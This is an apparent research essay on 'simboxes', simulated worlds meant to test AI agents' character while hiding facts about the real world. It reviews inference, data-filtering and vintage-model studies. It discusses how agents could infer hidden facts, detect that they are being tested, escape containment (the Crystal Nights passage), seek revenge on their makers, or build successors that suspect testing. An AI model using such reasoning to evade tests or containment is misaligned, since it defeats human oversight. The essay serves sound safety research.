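David Dalrymple's proposal, which Byrnes cited when he discussed processor design, doesn't depend on how intelligent the agent is. In his post *Side-channels*, Dalrymple argues that designers can stop information from entering a computation through side channels, which are unintended paths for information into or out of it. Engineers often say that side channels are inevitable, and Dalrymple accepts this for information going out, because a working computer always has physical effects that somebody nearby could measure.

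His argument starts with deterministic functions, rules that always give the same output for the same input. Doubling 7 gives 14 on a laptop, on an abacus, or in a universe with different physics. If a computer calculates such a function correctly, the result can't depend on where the computer is, what it is made of or who owns it. A simulation with an agent inside can also be such a function. The agent's thoughts are then part of the calculation, so they would be the same wherever anyone ran it. They can depend on facts about our world only through the inputs that people supply.

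The designers then have to choose the right inputs. Dalrymple's condition is that the inputs should be just as likely in a very different universe, such as one where atoms obey other laws and "octopus minds made of organosilicon" built the AI. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing beliefs in response to evidence, shows why this would work:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence in our universe / its probability in the other)

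If the inputs are equally likely in both universes, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same, however clever the agent is. If the inputs are eight times as likely in ours, the odds in favour of ours rise eightfold, and the agent gains three bits of evidence.

Dalrymple concludes that a task-specific AI trained in this way could not learn any particular facts about human psychology, viruses or biochemistry. At most, it could learn that if it is in a simulation, whoever runs the simulation has at least a certain amount of computing power, and he isn't sure it could learn even that.

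His best example is a program that learns Go by playing against itself, since it needs only the rules. He thinks this may be why people tend to feel that AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained this way, would be harmless however strong it became. He also suggests training an AI on a simulation of Newtonian physics with randomly shaped objects. This would be more useful to engineers but somewhat riskier, because a universe could have laws quite unlike Newton's. The usual collections of web pages and videos fail the condition badly.

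Cannell's kingdoms also fail this test, since octopus minds would be unlikely to write a story about a human village. His simboxes deliberately include a great deal of information about people so that the agents can learn to care for others, while Dalrymple would include none.

The condition also needs to cover the agent's architecture, since people in our world choose that too. An agent that does ML research and can examine its own network would have a substantial clue if it found that it was a transformer.

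### Number formats and imperfect machines

A commenter on *Side-channels* objected that even a deterministic program can reveal something about the computer it runs on. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so they have to round, and the order of a calculation can change the answer. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it gets 100.4, rounds to 100, then repeats this for a total of 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. From many such results, an agent might work out how the machine divides up its sums.

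The number format is another clue, because someone had to decide how many digits to keep, how to represent extremely small numbers, and what to do when a calculation has no answer.

Dalrymple replied that most of these choices are natural enough that computer makers in other universes would make them too. For example, binary numbers are the simplest kind, and he took our early move from decimal to binary machines as some evidence that others would do the same. He expected at least 10% of alien computers to treat extremely small numbers as ours do. By Bayes' rule, such a feature gives at most 3.3 bits of evidence for our world. He agreed that designers should filter out some details that are more arbitrary and vary between manufacturers even in our world.

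The commenter answered that a few bits per decision add up, and that nobody knows how many an AI would need. Twelve independent choices at three bits each would give 36 bits, enough to single out one computer design among about 69 billion equally likely ones. But the agent would first have to think of the right design, and the bits would identify a computer rather than a person. That matters for security, one of the sensitive facts, but would help little in manipulating an operator.

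Other commenters pointed out that real machines don't calculate functions perfectly, and that an unknown hardware fault might let in information that is supposed to be absent. Dalrymple agreed that no engineering is flawless, and had already made strict isolation and error correction part of his proposal. He cited a study of large computing clusters that found between 0.2 and 20 memory faults per billion device-hours. Training GPT-3, a large language model released in 2020, took roughly one to three million device-hours, so the expected number of faults in the whole run is between 0.0002 and 0.06. A run a hundred times as large might have several. He added that random faults carry no useful information about life on Earth.

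One critic found this argument partly circular because it proves that a perfectly deterministic system is safe but assumes that people can build one. Dalrymple answered that programs on blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, already have to run deterministically so that every computer on the network agrees on the result. He acknowledged that making AI training deterministic would take more work, but thought it needn't slow training down.

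His condition shows that premise 3 is false for some useful discoveries, however intelligent the agent is. Gaspard's random games and the search that found backpropagation by imitating random networks both came close to meeting this condition, but a project to improve an English language model on one company's chips would not.

### Facts that designers leave out

Dalrymple avoids the problem of inference by keeping all information about our world out of the inputs. Most developers would find it easier to give an AI realistic data and remove only the dangerous parts, but this fails if the AI can infer those parts from what remains.

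In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this with GPT-3.5, a language model OpenAI released in 2022. They gave five well-known cities meaningless names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and trained the model further on statements about each one's distance and direction from other cities. The other cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no single statement revealed much about a hidden city's location. They also added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised. The training data included about 5,000 statements for each hidden city.

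When the researchers then asked the model what City 50337 was, without the statements in its prompt and without letting it reason in writing, it named the right city 56% of the time on average. It could also use what it had inferred to answer multiple-choice questions about what people eat there, giving the correct food an average probability of 57%, even when the other options came from neighbouring countries.

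They tried four other tasks:

- In one, the model saw individual coin flips and had to judge how biased each coin was. GPT-3.5's answers distinguished a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance in 22 of 24 trained models, though a statistician would need at least 122 flips to do so with 90% confidence.
- In another, it saw pairs of numbers and often managed to write down the function that connected them, such as adding 14.
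- When two unnamed functions produced the numbers, it did poorly, though better than chance.
- In a puzzle about hidden zeros and ones, it gave the correct values an average probability of 80%.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both models. The researchers still called the ability unreliable and thought the models of the time were unlikely to manage the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

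The result of the city experiment depends on what the model already knew. It had learned about Paris, including its location and food, so the new statements only had to connect those facts to an unfamiliar name. An agent that had never heard of France could use the same distances to place City 50337 on a map, but it could not infer what people ate there. The experiment therefore shows that removing a few facts from a broadly trained model may not stop it from inferring them, but it is much weaker evidence about an agent that knows nothing about the subject.

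Later research has found more inferences of this kind. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models that were told two relationships among three people or things, such as who is older than whom, could infer the third. Large enough models answered reliably in most of 14 settings, including with names they had never seen. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which models trained to choose risky options would, in some circumstances, call themselves risky, though nobody had told them so. A simbox agent with the same ability might learn something about its training by observing its own habits.

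False information may be no safer than missing information. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), earlier experiments found that models absorb more from sources that have proved reliable. In 2010, Cannell proposed falsifying some facts about brains and computers. An agent whose own experiments contradicted several of these claims might stop trusting the rest.

Asking an agent what it knows won't show developers everything it could infer. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) taught models an arbitrary code, such as "crab" for every European place and "zebra" for every Asian one, without explaining it. They then asked about places they had left out, so a model that had learned the label for Paris had to work out that Munich should have the same one.

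Some known facts supported this kind of inference and others didn't. Mehri and Schütze tested 11 models on 70 kinds of fact and measured how easily a simple formula could read each fact from a model's internal activity. Within each model, this measure correlated with success on the left-out cases at between 0.87 and 0.92, and at between 0.70 and 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model could recall the facts, how common they were in its training text, and the size of each set. A developer could use this measure to find out which facts an agent can build on, but would have to know which facts to check.

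### Realistic chips and datasets, but no people

Suppose the designers of a research simbox give the agents realistic chips and datasets but remove every mention of humans. What the agents could infer about us would depend on which details remained.

An agent could learn something about how factories work from a chip whose arithmetic is much faster than its memory. Cannell attributes the gap partly to economics, since manufacturers can make memory more cheaply when they keep it separate from the processor. But across all the worlds an agent might imagine, the speed of memory probably has almost nothing to do with what frightens people or makes them trust a stranger. Yudkowsky's own rule is that no amount of intelligence could extract an answer from a correlation of zero. Premise 3 therefore looks false when the agent has only general facts about chips and the secret is human psychology. It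 looks much stronger when the agent has an exact copy of a real chip and the secret is computer security, because the copy would contain any flaws in the chip's design.

Datasets are harder to make safe. CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs used in the algorithm search, has categories for cats, trucks and aeroplanes, among others, but none for people. An agent could still infer from it that somebody keeps small animals, moves heavy loads and flies. Pictures of seats and doors in a larger collection would suggest the size and shape of our bodies. A table of film ratings would record human taste even if it described no individual person. Text would reveal the most, even with the passages about people removed, because people wrote all of it for other people to read.

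Disguising the data might not do much to hide the real world. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a language model on five pairs of scientific explanations, three from history and two invented, by asking which explanation in each pair reinterpreted the existing theory. The model was right 87% of the time with the usual names and 48% of the time with the names replaced, which is about the same as guessing. But even with the names replaced, it chose correctly every time for Einstein's theory of relativity, because it recognised the algebra. An agent raised in a simbox would have nothing to recognise, since it would not have read about Einstein, but a model that had learned from human text, like those that did ML research in 2026, might recognise a great deal.

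The scrambled photographs that Real and colleagues used would probably reveal less, although they must keep some statistical patterns, because otherwise there would have been nothing to learn. A very capable agent with enough examples might recover part of the original structure, much as the people in Yudkowsky's story recover a five-dimensional space from a list of bits. Whether it could then infer that people exist would depend on what it already knew about worlds that contain them.

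The absence of anyone who could have made a piece of technology could also be a clue. A processor has billions of parts and takes decades of engineering to develop, so an agent that used one would have good reason to ask who made it. If its world had no factories or engineers, the most reasonable answer would be that someone outside had supplied the chip. The designers could invent an industry and a history to explain it, but the agents would then have to grow up in a technological civilisation, with the words and ideas that Cannell's filter is meant to keep from them.

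## Keeping ML research out of the simulation, or replacing it with magic

Cannell's own simboxes contain no chips, so they don't need an invented chip industry. He replied to Millidge that agents would do ML research only after graduating to the real world.

In his plan, the agents are the subjects of an experiment run by researchers outside the simulation. The agents don't have to understand ML, just as a mouse in a drug trial doesn't have to understand chemistry. The developers use everything they know about ML to design an architecture for real chips, then raise agents with that architecture in a simulated kingdom of wizards and watch how they turn out. Because the developers already know about our world, they have no reason to show it to the agents.

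Premise 1 then doesn't apply, because it concerns insights that agents find in the simulation. People can still make ML discoveries with a simbox, for instance that one learning rule produces kinder adult agents than another. That rule already runs on our hardware, so they don't need to check whether it suits our chips. The search for Disco57 worked in a similar way. Cannell told Millidge that DeepMind was already on this path in 2022, testing new architectures in Atari games and then in worlds like Minecraft.

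### What graduates

Cannell uses "graduation" for two events. The operators might release an individual agent with its memories, and it would then have to learn about our world as an adult. Or they might release only the architecture, using it to train a new agent from scratch in the real world. He told one critic that the second is his main plan, and that it doesn't require carrying over memories or even whole trained networks.

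An agent released from the simulation could want revenge on its makers, a risk that retraining mostly avoids. In June 2023 another LessWrong author proposed a similar scheme, and a commenter asked how a compassionate agent would react on learning that its makers had destroyed every agent of its kind that failed to please them. The author added revenge to a list of ways the plan could fail. As a precaution, the author suggested that characters played by humans should lie to the agents and insult them, to see whether the agents stay kind once they are stronger than those characters. A newly trained agent would have no such grievance of its own, though it could read about what happened to its predecessors.

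Retraining removes the limits that kept those predecessors harmless. Cannell notes in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* that a simbox restricts an agent's computing power somewhat and its training data a great deal. An agent with the same architecture, trained on the whole internet, could become far more capable than any the judges had watched.

Such an agent can do ML research with real chips and real papers. It will learn a great deal about us, and the operators will allow this because they now rely on its character instead of its ignorance. So Cannell's reply avoids Millidge's dilemma only if the test of its character is reliable.

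Suppose one architecture in ten produces altruistic agents, and a simbox passes 99% of those architectures and 5% of the others. Of 1,000 architectures, it would pass 99 good ones and 45 bad ones, so nearly a third of those that passed would be dangerous. Requiring each architecture to pass in three different worlds would cut that to about one in a thousand if the errors were independent, but errors with a common cause are not. For example, an architecture whose agents are kind only until they learn to edit their own minds will pass in every world that prevents them from doing so.

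### When a tested agent learns about computers

One of Cannell's critics strongly favoured testing in a sandbox before release, but worried that the same starting code might produce a well-behaved agent there and a dangerous one in the real world. Cannell agreed that simboxes don't guarantee safety. He compared them to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used to measure progress in computer vision. Researchers could use ImageNet to find out which network was better, but they still had to invent the network.

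He thinks developers can handle the difference between the two worlds by testing a wide enough range of scenarios. He expects this to be easier in one way than simulating a nuclear weapon, where a small error in the physics can ruin the result. His definition of alignment mentions only what agents want and do, not the physics of their world.

Human history gives him some support. Cannell told Millidge that the architecture of the human brain has hardly changed in a few thousand years, so he saw no great disadvantage in training agents in historical worlds. He was talking about the plan's drawbacks, but the same fact bears on character. People with much the same brains as ancient farmers now grow up with computers and still love their children, but none of them can rewrite their own brains. History is therefore some evidence about agents that learn what a computer is, but very little evidence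 about agents that use one to redesign themselves.

A definition that contains no physics also doesn't guarantee that training will produce the same behaviour in every world. The critic who raised the problem of starting code gave the example of a simple animatronic robot, which creates a strong but false impression that it has a mind. An AI that worked to empower such robots would be doing the wrong thing. Cannell replied that people are kind to animals, and even to imaginary beings, because the mechanism behind human altruism is very general, "arguably overly general!" If so, whom or what an agent serves depends partly on what it meets. A medieval village has no talking toys, companies or chatbots, so the judges would never find out whether an agent would mistake such things for people.

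Cannell's account of how altruism develops gives a further reason for doubt. An agent that lives among others will learn to predict what they want, but nobody can say in advance where in its network that knowledge will form, so the designers can't wire it to the agent's goals beforehand. He thinks evolution solved this problem with crude inborn detectors. A baby's face detector responds to a pattern about as simple as a smiley face, but its activity matches that of the brain circuits learning about real faces, which lets it locate and connect to them. The inborn wiring then benefits from what those circuits learn.

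*LOVE in a simbox is all you need* adds that this connection has to form during a critical period, and that it can go wrong if early experience differs too much from what evolution prepared the animal for. For AI, the paper suggests making the detector from a trained agent. Developers would raise some agents in a simulated world, find the circuits that represent what others want, and build a cut-down copy of those circuits into later agents.

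That detector would come from a simulated kingdom of wizards, whereas a new agent trained on the internet would meet other people largely as text and video, so the detector might connect to the wrong circuits or to none. The developers would discover the problem only in the one training run outside a simulation. They could lower the risk by giving the new agent a childhood like those of its predecessors and showing it the internet later. Cannell expects something like this anyway, with about five years of basic experience before the agent goes online.

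Another commenter worried about what happens when an agent discovers where its own mind is. In the kind of simulated world Chalmers described, no object contains the agent's mind, so training never rewards or punishes the agent for tampering with it. In our world, the agent could find the files that make it up. Cannell answered that people believed for much of history that mind and matter are separate, and that any AI powerful enough to worry about could probably adjust to the truth. This addresses what the agent would believe, but the commenter was also asking what it would do with the new opportunity to tamper with its own mind. Retraining doesn't help, because the new agent would be the first of its architecture to have that opportunity.

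The commenter suggested building the agents as patterns within the simulation's own physics, so that they could find and experiment on themselves there. The operators could then watch what they did.

### How much room is left for improvement

An agent that learns to program may still be much like the one the judges approved if it can't improve itself very far. Cannell thinks it can't, because in his view brains leave little room for better algorithms, and he argued that most progress in deep learning has come from more computing power and data.

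Millidge agreed that the known scaling laws make a sudden explosion of intelligence very unlikely, but those laws cover only larger networks and more data. He pointed out that in 2022 nobody had properly measured what happens when a system improves its own design, because no system did so much. He guessed that the returns would diminish there too, but he could imagine a much better kind of mind that combined a brain-like network with a fast serial processor, which evolution couldn't have built out of biological parts. Even if the brain is the best machine that can be made from living cells, it could fall far short of such a mind.

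In reply, Cannell mentioned theoretical work on the limits of learning. Standard training adds a small amount to the strength of each connection in a network or subtracts it. If the circuits a network needs follow a log-normal distribution, in which values range over many orders of magnitude, methods that multiply instead of adding should eventually do better. For example, a connection takes about 100 steps to grow from 0.001 to 1 by adding 0.01 each time, but only ten by doubling. Cannell cited this work as a sign that theory can set bounds on improvement. It also suggests that the standard method may not have reached those bounds.

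His hardware estimates also leave some room for an agent to reduce the memory it needs. About ten graphics processors from 2022 could match his figure for the brain's computing speed, but he expects the first human-level AI to need far more, mainly because its connections would fill about ten terabytes of memory. An agent that learned to store its mind in a tenth of the space would be no smarter, but it could copy itself to a much smaller computer.

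Millidge thought simboxes could reveal very little about rapid self-improvement if there is enough room for it. In that case, he thought, researchers should look for goals they can prove safe across huge gains in ability, if such goals exist, and for ways to build AIs that can't improve themselves quickly or don't want to. Cannell argued that any rival to his plan would have to either skip adequate testing or stop selecting designs for both intelligence and altruism. A proof of safety would be an alternative to testing, but Millidge didn't claim to have one.

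### Magic as a test of invention

Cannell includes magic to measure agents' inventiveness without showing them any of our technology. He doesn't expect them to discover anything useful by studying it. Magic also suits a medieval setting, since nearly every society without advanced technology has believed in it.

Millidge objected that discoveries about magic would be useless in the real world. This matters to anyone who wants to use the AI's inventions, but not to someone who only wants to measure how inventive it is. Similarly, a teacher already knows the answers to her exam, but she learns a good deal about her students by marking it.

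Suppose a fire spell needs three of twenty herbs in the right order. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible recipes, so an agent that tried them at random would need about 3,420 attempts on average. If the ten herbs that grow in wet ground never burn, an agent that noticed this could rule them out, leaving 720 recipes and an average of about 360 attempts. An architecture whose agents usually succeed within 400 attempts is probably better at forming theories than one whose agents need 3,000, and the operators can learn this even though the recipes are of no use to them.

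Such a test has a ceiling, because once the agents have found every spell, the operators can no longer distinguish a good inventor from a brilliant one. The scores may also depend on which world is used, since the same language models did much better in one of Zhang's invented worlds than in another.

A different problem arises when people write the magic system, because an agent could score well by getting better at guessing how writers think. Writers tend to make rare ingredients powerful and to hide a riddle's answer where a clever reader would look. Learning to guess these choices would be of little use in chemistry, but it would teach the agent some human psychology.

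Operators can use magical versions of dangerous technologies, such as the spells that stand in for nuclear weapons, to test agents' character as well as their ability to invent. The operators already know what these spells do, so they only need to find out which agents would use them.

Millidge's objection doesn't cover every magic system, because people can write rules without knowing all their consequences. The rules of Go are short, but programs have found strategies that expert players had missed. Designers could therefore build an unsolved problem into the rules of their magic and use the agents' solution.

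For instance, suppose an enchantment combines two square tables of numbers carved in stone, and each multiplication burns a crystal. For tables with two rows and two columns, the obvious ritual burns eight crystals. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven multiplications, and an apprentice trying to save crystals might find it too. For larger tables, nobody knows the smallest possible number. If an apprentice found a ritual for those that burned fewer crystals than any known method, the operators could translate it into a program for multiplying matrices, which takes up most of a neural network's computing time, and the apprentice would have learned nothing about our chips.

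Magic can therefore produce world-independent insights, but it can't produce world-specific ones unless the designers build facts about our world into the spells.

### Programming as a kind of spell

The 2023 scheme ruled out programming in any form, and the agents' world would have no computers and no mention of AI. The scheme's author wanted AI developers, game designers and writers to build a shared simbox as a large open-source project, so that developers could make many attempts at alignment, much as SpaceX lost three rockets before its fourth reached orbit. Workers would adapt real texts on logic and mathematics, and three other people would check each text for anything that revealed the real world.

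The author proposed measuring intelligence by technical progress, for instance by whether agents who start with medieval tools invent the steam engine. As with magic, the operators would gain a measurement but no new invention. But a steam engine works only if heat and pressure behave much as they do in our world, so the agents would have to learn some real physics, which Cannell's magic avoids.

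One commenter thought the scheme depended mainly on recursive self-improvement, and argued that testing agents in a simulation where they can't program shows little about how they will behave once they can. Someone in the same discussion suggested letting agents program through a fictional system of magic, without any mention of computers. The author thought this would make agents much more likely to suspect they were inside a computer, and would give them many clues that somebody was testing them.

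This fear seems reasonable for a full programming language. An apprentice who writes spells that repeat, check conditions and call other spells knows how instructions can run a small world, and may well ask whether instructions run the larger one. Cannell's agents are supposed to lack the idea of computation, but this apprentice would have it under another name. It could also use the skill to attack real computers if it ever reached them. The crystal ritual is less risky because it needs only arithmetic.

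But designers may find it hard to allow only arithmetic. People have built simple computers out of flowing water, and the scheme's author worried that agents might do so too. One proposed alarm would therefore pause the simulation if its use of computing power suddenly rose.

The author suggested testing agents without programming first and adding it later, since each run might cost hundreds of millions of dollars. This order makes sense because agents that are cruel in a world without computers have already failed. A pass would be harder to interpret. The author expected that an agent that did what people wanted in all of a million varied situations would probably do so outside the simulation too, and that learning to program would not change this. If the trials were independent, a million successes would imply, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about three in a million. But that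 figure applies only to situations like those in the trials, none of which would involve programming.

For self-improvement, the scheme would have each AI that passed its test design a slightly more intelligent one, which would be tested in a fresh simbox before designing the next. Operators would then have each new algorithm before testing it, which answers Millidge's complaint that they can't simulate algorithms they don't have. But the risk would add up over generations. If each generation had a 1% chance of being dangerous and passing anyway, the chance of at least one such failure in 20 generations would be about 18%.

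A dangerous graduate would also know all about simboxes, so it could design a successor with an innate suspicion that it was being tested, much as evolution gave babies an innate ability to detect faces. The operators could keep every modern fact out of the successor's world and still miss one built into its network.

### A world whose makers want its inventions

A commenter on the 2023 scheme recommended a story in which simulated beings do reprogram themselves, Greg Egan's *Crystal Nights* (2008). In the story, a billionaire named Daniel Cliff owns a processor far faster than any other and uses it to evolve intelligent life. He wants the beings' inventions, and in particular wants them to make him immortal before his rivals build something similar.

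Daniel's creatures, the Phites, look like crabs and live on a simulated planet called Sapphire, where the physics is about as simple as a game's. Their bodies and brains are made of small beads that they can see and rearrange. Once they have language, he makes them immortal, but he has to stop them having children because the processor has no room for more. He hopes they will learn enough about the outside world to design the larger computer they need.

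For a long time, the discoveries made in Sapphire are of no use to Daniel, as Millidge would expect. Sapphire's equivalent of Newton, for example, discovers laws that Daniel's employees wrote.

The Phites then learn to improve their brains. The beads actually do the Phites' thinking, so a better arrangement of beads makes the Phites think better, and no employee has to supply a better algorithm. Egan thus avoids the problem of Millidge's potion by making minds out of the simulation's own physics, as the commenter on Cannell's plan suggested. Daniel also gets a real advance in AI from a world unlike ours. He could copy an improved Phite to another computer and it would still be cleverer, even if neither he nor the Phite knew anything about the other's physics.

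This is an exception to both halves of Millidge's dilemma, since the discovery works in our world and leaks nothing about it. This is possible because the Phites' architecture is already part of both worlds. But Daniel can no longer supervise the improved Phites, because they adopt a language that his software can't translate, even with complete access to their brains. He freezes the simulation and hires a dozen more linguists, who make no progress in six months. The Phites had found the improvement by trying thousands of small changes on themselves and noticing how each one felt, and had written very little of this down. Daniel eventually arranges for some Phites to refuse the improvement so that the others will have to explain things in the old language.

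Human judges in a simbox would face the same difficulty. Cannell wants them to read agents' thoughts, which they might manage with the original agents but not with agents that had redesigned their own minds.

A better computer, unlike a better mind, has to work with real atoms, so Daniel tells one Phite, named Primo by his software, that their world is a simulation and asks him to learn the science of ours. He also gives the Phites control of a small real laboratory with lasers, samples of the stable elements and a microscope that can move single atoms. They build an atomic-scale computer and work out the structure of matter within a day. By evening they have used the equipment to create a new universe, and they escape into it with the processors, leaving Daniel with burns over 60% of his body.

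Egan invented the physics of the escape, so the story isn't evidence of how likely one is. The story also differs from Cannell's plan. The Phites think millions of times faster than people, while Cannell expects the first human-level AIs to run not much faster than people. The Phites also have access to a laboratory, which Cannell's rules would forbid. And Daniel never tests what the Phites would do with power over him. His software only suppresses ideas he dislikes, which makes loyalty look more common than it is.

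The story is more useful for showing which facts can turn out to be sensitive. The Phites escape using particle physics, without having to persuade anyone. Designers worried about manipulation would hide human psychology but might think particle physics harmless. Daniel does tell Primo some things a manipulator could use, including that he is mortal, needs allies and could have prevented the deaths of Primo's parents.

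He never gets his computer. One of his former employees guesses that the Phites were only forty or fifty years ahead of human physicists and leaves to study particle physics, now that he knows it is possible to make a universe.

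## Can the simulation be tuned?

Egan's billionaire hides all of our physics from the Phites and then gives them a laboratory, but simbox designers have many choices between those extremes. They can set fidelity separately for physics, computing hardware, language, people and existing ML methods. For example, a world might have our gravity but nobody like us in it, or people with our psychology but no electricity. Each discovery depends on only some features of the world, so designers can look for settings that supply those features and little else.

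The table compares seven designs, roughly in increasing order of how much they share with our world. The first two are Dalrymple's examples of inputs that contain little information about us, and the last is a locked-down copy of an ordinary computer. The third and fourth columns are judgements rather than measurements.

| Design | What it shares with our world | What could transfer | What leaks |
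|---|---|---|---|
| Go, learned by self-play | Mathematics and the rules of one game | Methods of search and learning | Almost nothing |
| Simple mechanics with random shapes | Something like Newton's laws | Learning rules, ways to control machines | The rough form of our everyday physics |
| Minecraft-like world | Space, materials, tools, other agents | Learning rules, simple tests of character | Some of Earth's plants and animals, and what people enjoy in a game |
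| Fantasy world with books | Language, motives, stories | Fuller tests of character | Human psychology, and anything modern the writers let slip |
| Historical period | Real places, people and customs | Tests of character in a realistic society | Human psychology, and history up to that date |
| Language model trained on filtered text | Most human writing | Much research on language models | Whatever the filter keeps or misses |
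| Modern software sandbox | Real code, tools and papers | Most ML discoveries | People, computer security, and how developers test AI |

As the worlds become more realistic, leakage rises earlier than research value. Agents in a fantasy world with books learn a great deal about how people think, but that world is hardly more useful to an ML researcher than a Minecraft-like one. The extra detail serves Cannell's test of character. The big gain for research comes in the last two rows, where agents can read real text or run real code, and those designs also reveal the most about us.

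Small details can matter too. Players of the real Minecraft have built working computers from its switches and wiring, so designers who want a world without computing would have to remove those parts.

### The narrator of the text game

Cannell's simplest design, a text adventure, can reveal facts about people because a language model trained on human writing runs it. If an agent tells an innkeeper that his brother is dead, the model will base the innkeeper's reply on what people have written about grief. The agent learns how people grieve, although no designer decided to put that into the world. So the design may not belong near the top of the table, even though it needs no realistic physics.

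An agent can also ask a simulated medieval scholar whether a machine could think. If the scholar is played by a model trained on the internet, the training data included many answers to that question, and an instruction to stay medieval may not keep them all out of the reply. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) cites other researchers' argument that neither prompting a modern model nor training it further removes its anachronisms.

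People could not read everything such a narrator wrote. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Cannell estimates that a year of human experience is equivalent to about 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Twenty years in a text game would therefore give an agent about two billion tokens of narration. Automatic checks could catch the word "computer", but would have more trouble with a plot that only someone who knew about computers would think of.

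The richer designs have the same problem wherever a language model writes their books or fills in their cities. Designers could reduce it by using a model that knows less about our world. Researchers have tried making such models, either by removing certain subjects from the training text or by training only on text from before a certain date.

### Removing a subject from the training text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models ignorant of biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. They compiled a list of technical terms and removed every document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase and those it classified as harmless were kept, which reduced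 the share removed from that phase to about 5%.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter. They found no loss of ability on subjects unrelated to the filtered biology, and the filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice test of this biology, so the researchers also used stricter versions to measure what the models still knew. In one version, models judged each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance.

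O'Brien and colleagues then tried to add the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models still resisted learning it after 10,000 training steps, whereas methods that suppress knowledge after training usually fail within a few hundred. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid one of those methods, but it did not restore the filtered knowledge.

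The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant summary. The filter had removed facts from the models' memory without affecting their ability to understand those facts. In a simbox, one forbidden book could therefore give an agent much of the knowledge a filter had removed, for as long as the agent had the book open.

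Adding false information didn't help. The researchers had another model rewrite the biology papers with errors and mixed the results into the training text. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and further training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the papers made the models familiar enough with the field to exploit clues in the test, and that scattered errors didn't produce a coherent false belief. Cannell's 2010 plan to falsify facts about brains and computers would probably need a consistent invented science, which is much more work than changing a few numbers.

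How well this would work for a simbox depends on what must be kept secret. Computer security and AI testing, like dangerous biology, are narrow subjects with their own vocabularies, so a filter might remove most documents about them. But an ML researcher needs to read and write code, and a good programmer can find a flaw in a program without having read about security.

Information about human psychology is much harder to remove, since novels, advertisements, court records and recipes all contain some. A filter that removed all of these texts would leave little to train on.

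The filtered models were also small by 2026 standards, and the tests measured their recall. A more capable model might infer some of the missing facts, as GPT-3.5 did with the hidden cities.

### Models that stop at a date

A cutoff date removes far more than a list of terms does. Several groups have trained "vintage" language models from scratch on text written before a chosen year. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes one family, Ranke-4B, whose models have four billion parameters and were trained on 80 billion tokens of text, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. These models resemble the historical simbox in the table, except that they learn about the period from text instead of inside a simulation of it.

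The largest is talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They filtered the text with a classifier to detect phrases from later years, but a good deal of later material got through. An earlier, smaller version could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name laws from his New Deal. The full model can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

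Later facts get into old text in several ways. A library may record the wrong date for a book, or a modern editor may add an introduction and footnotes. Scanned pages carry library stamps and catalogue numbers, and *A Language Model from 1913* mentions a model trained on London text from 1800 to 1875 that sometimes writes "Digitized by Google". When Levine and colleagues used modern AI to transcribe old pages, it inserted modern facts. Older transcription software doesn't invent facts, but it makes so many mistakes that a model learns only 30% as efficiently from its output as from a human transcription.

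Liu describes an even larger failure. To build a model of Chinese writing from before 1840, Liu initially dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This method confused the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, with the sixth-century Liang dynasty. When Liu gave the finished model a list of emperors' reigns ending with the one current in 1840, it began to write the name of the next reign.

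Liu then dated the books again with the help of a language model, dropped 825 that it couldn't date, and deleted paragraphs that mentioned later people or events. A search for clues that the cleaning rules hadn't used still found at least four whole books that appeared to be from after 1840. Those four made up only 0.05% of the text. The search also found a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

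None of Liu's tests on the finished model revealed this contamination. The main test compared how well the model and a modern one predicted passages from court histories. The difficulty of the passages for Liu's model, relative to the modern one, was 38% greater for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820, as Liu had hoped. But the increase was gradual and began decades before 1840, and the court chronicles that supplied much of the later history in the training text stop in 1820. Simbox designers who questioned their agents and found no modern knowledge would have similarly weak evidence that there was none, so they would have to check the training text as well.

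A model can also pick up modern tastes when it is trained to answer questions. Levine and colleagues trained talkie with examples from historical etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but they also had Claude judge its answers and rewarded the ones Claude preferred. They concede that this makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period, and the smaller version ended up speaking in the style of a listicle. Cannell's agents never see the judges' scores, so they couldn't pick up the judges' tastes this way.

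### What vintage models can work out

To measure how much training on old text reduces ability, Levine and colleagues trained a second model on modern web pages, using the same design and the same amount of computing. The modern model did better on average, but removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models were similar at basic language and arithmetic. The researchers suspect that bad transcription and a different mix of subjects explain at least part of the remaining gap.

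Other vintage models show a similar pattern. *A Language Model from 1913* reports that its own model scored 43% on a test of school science questions and talkie scored 56%. A modern model with only four billion parameters scored 77%, though it had many other advantages.

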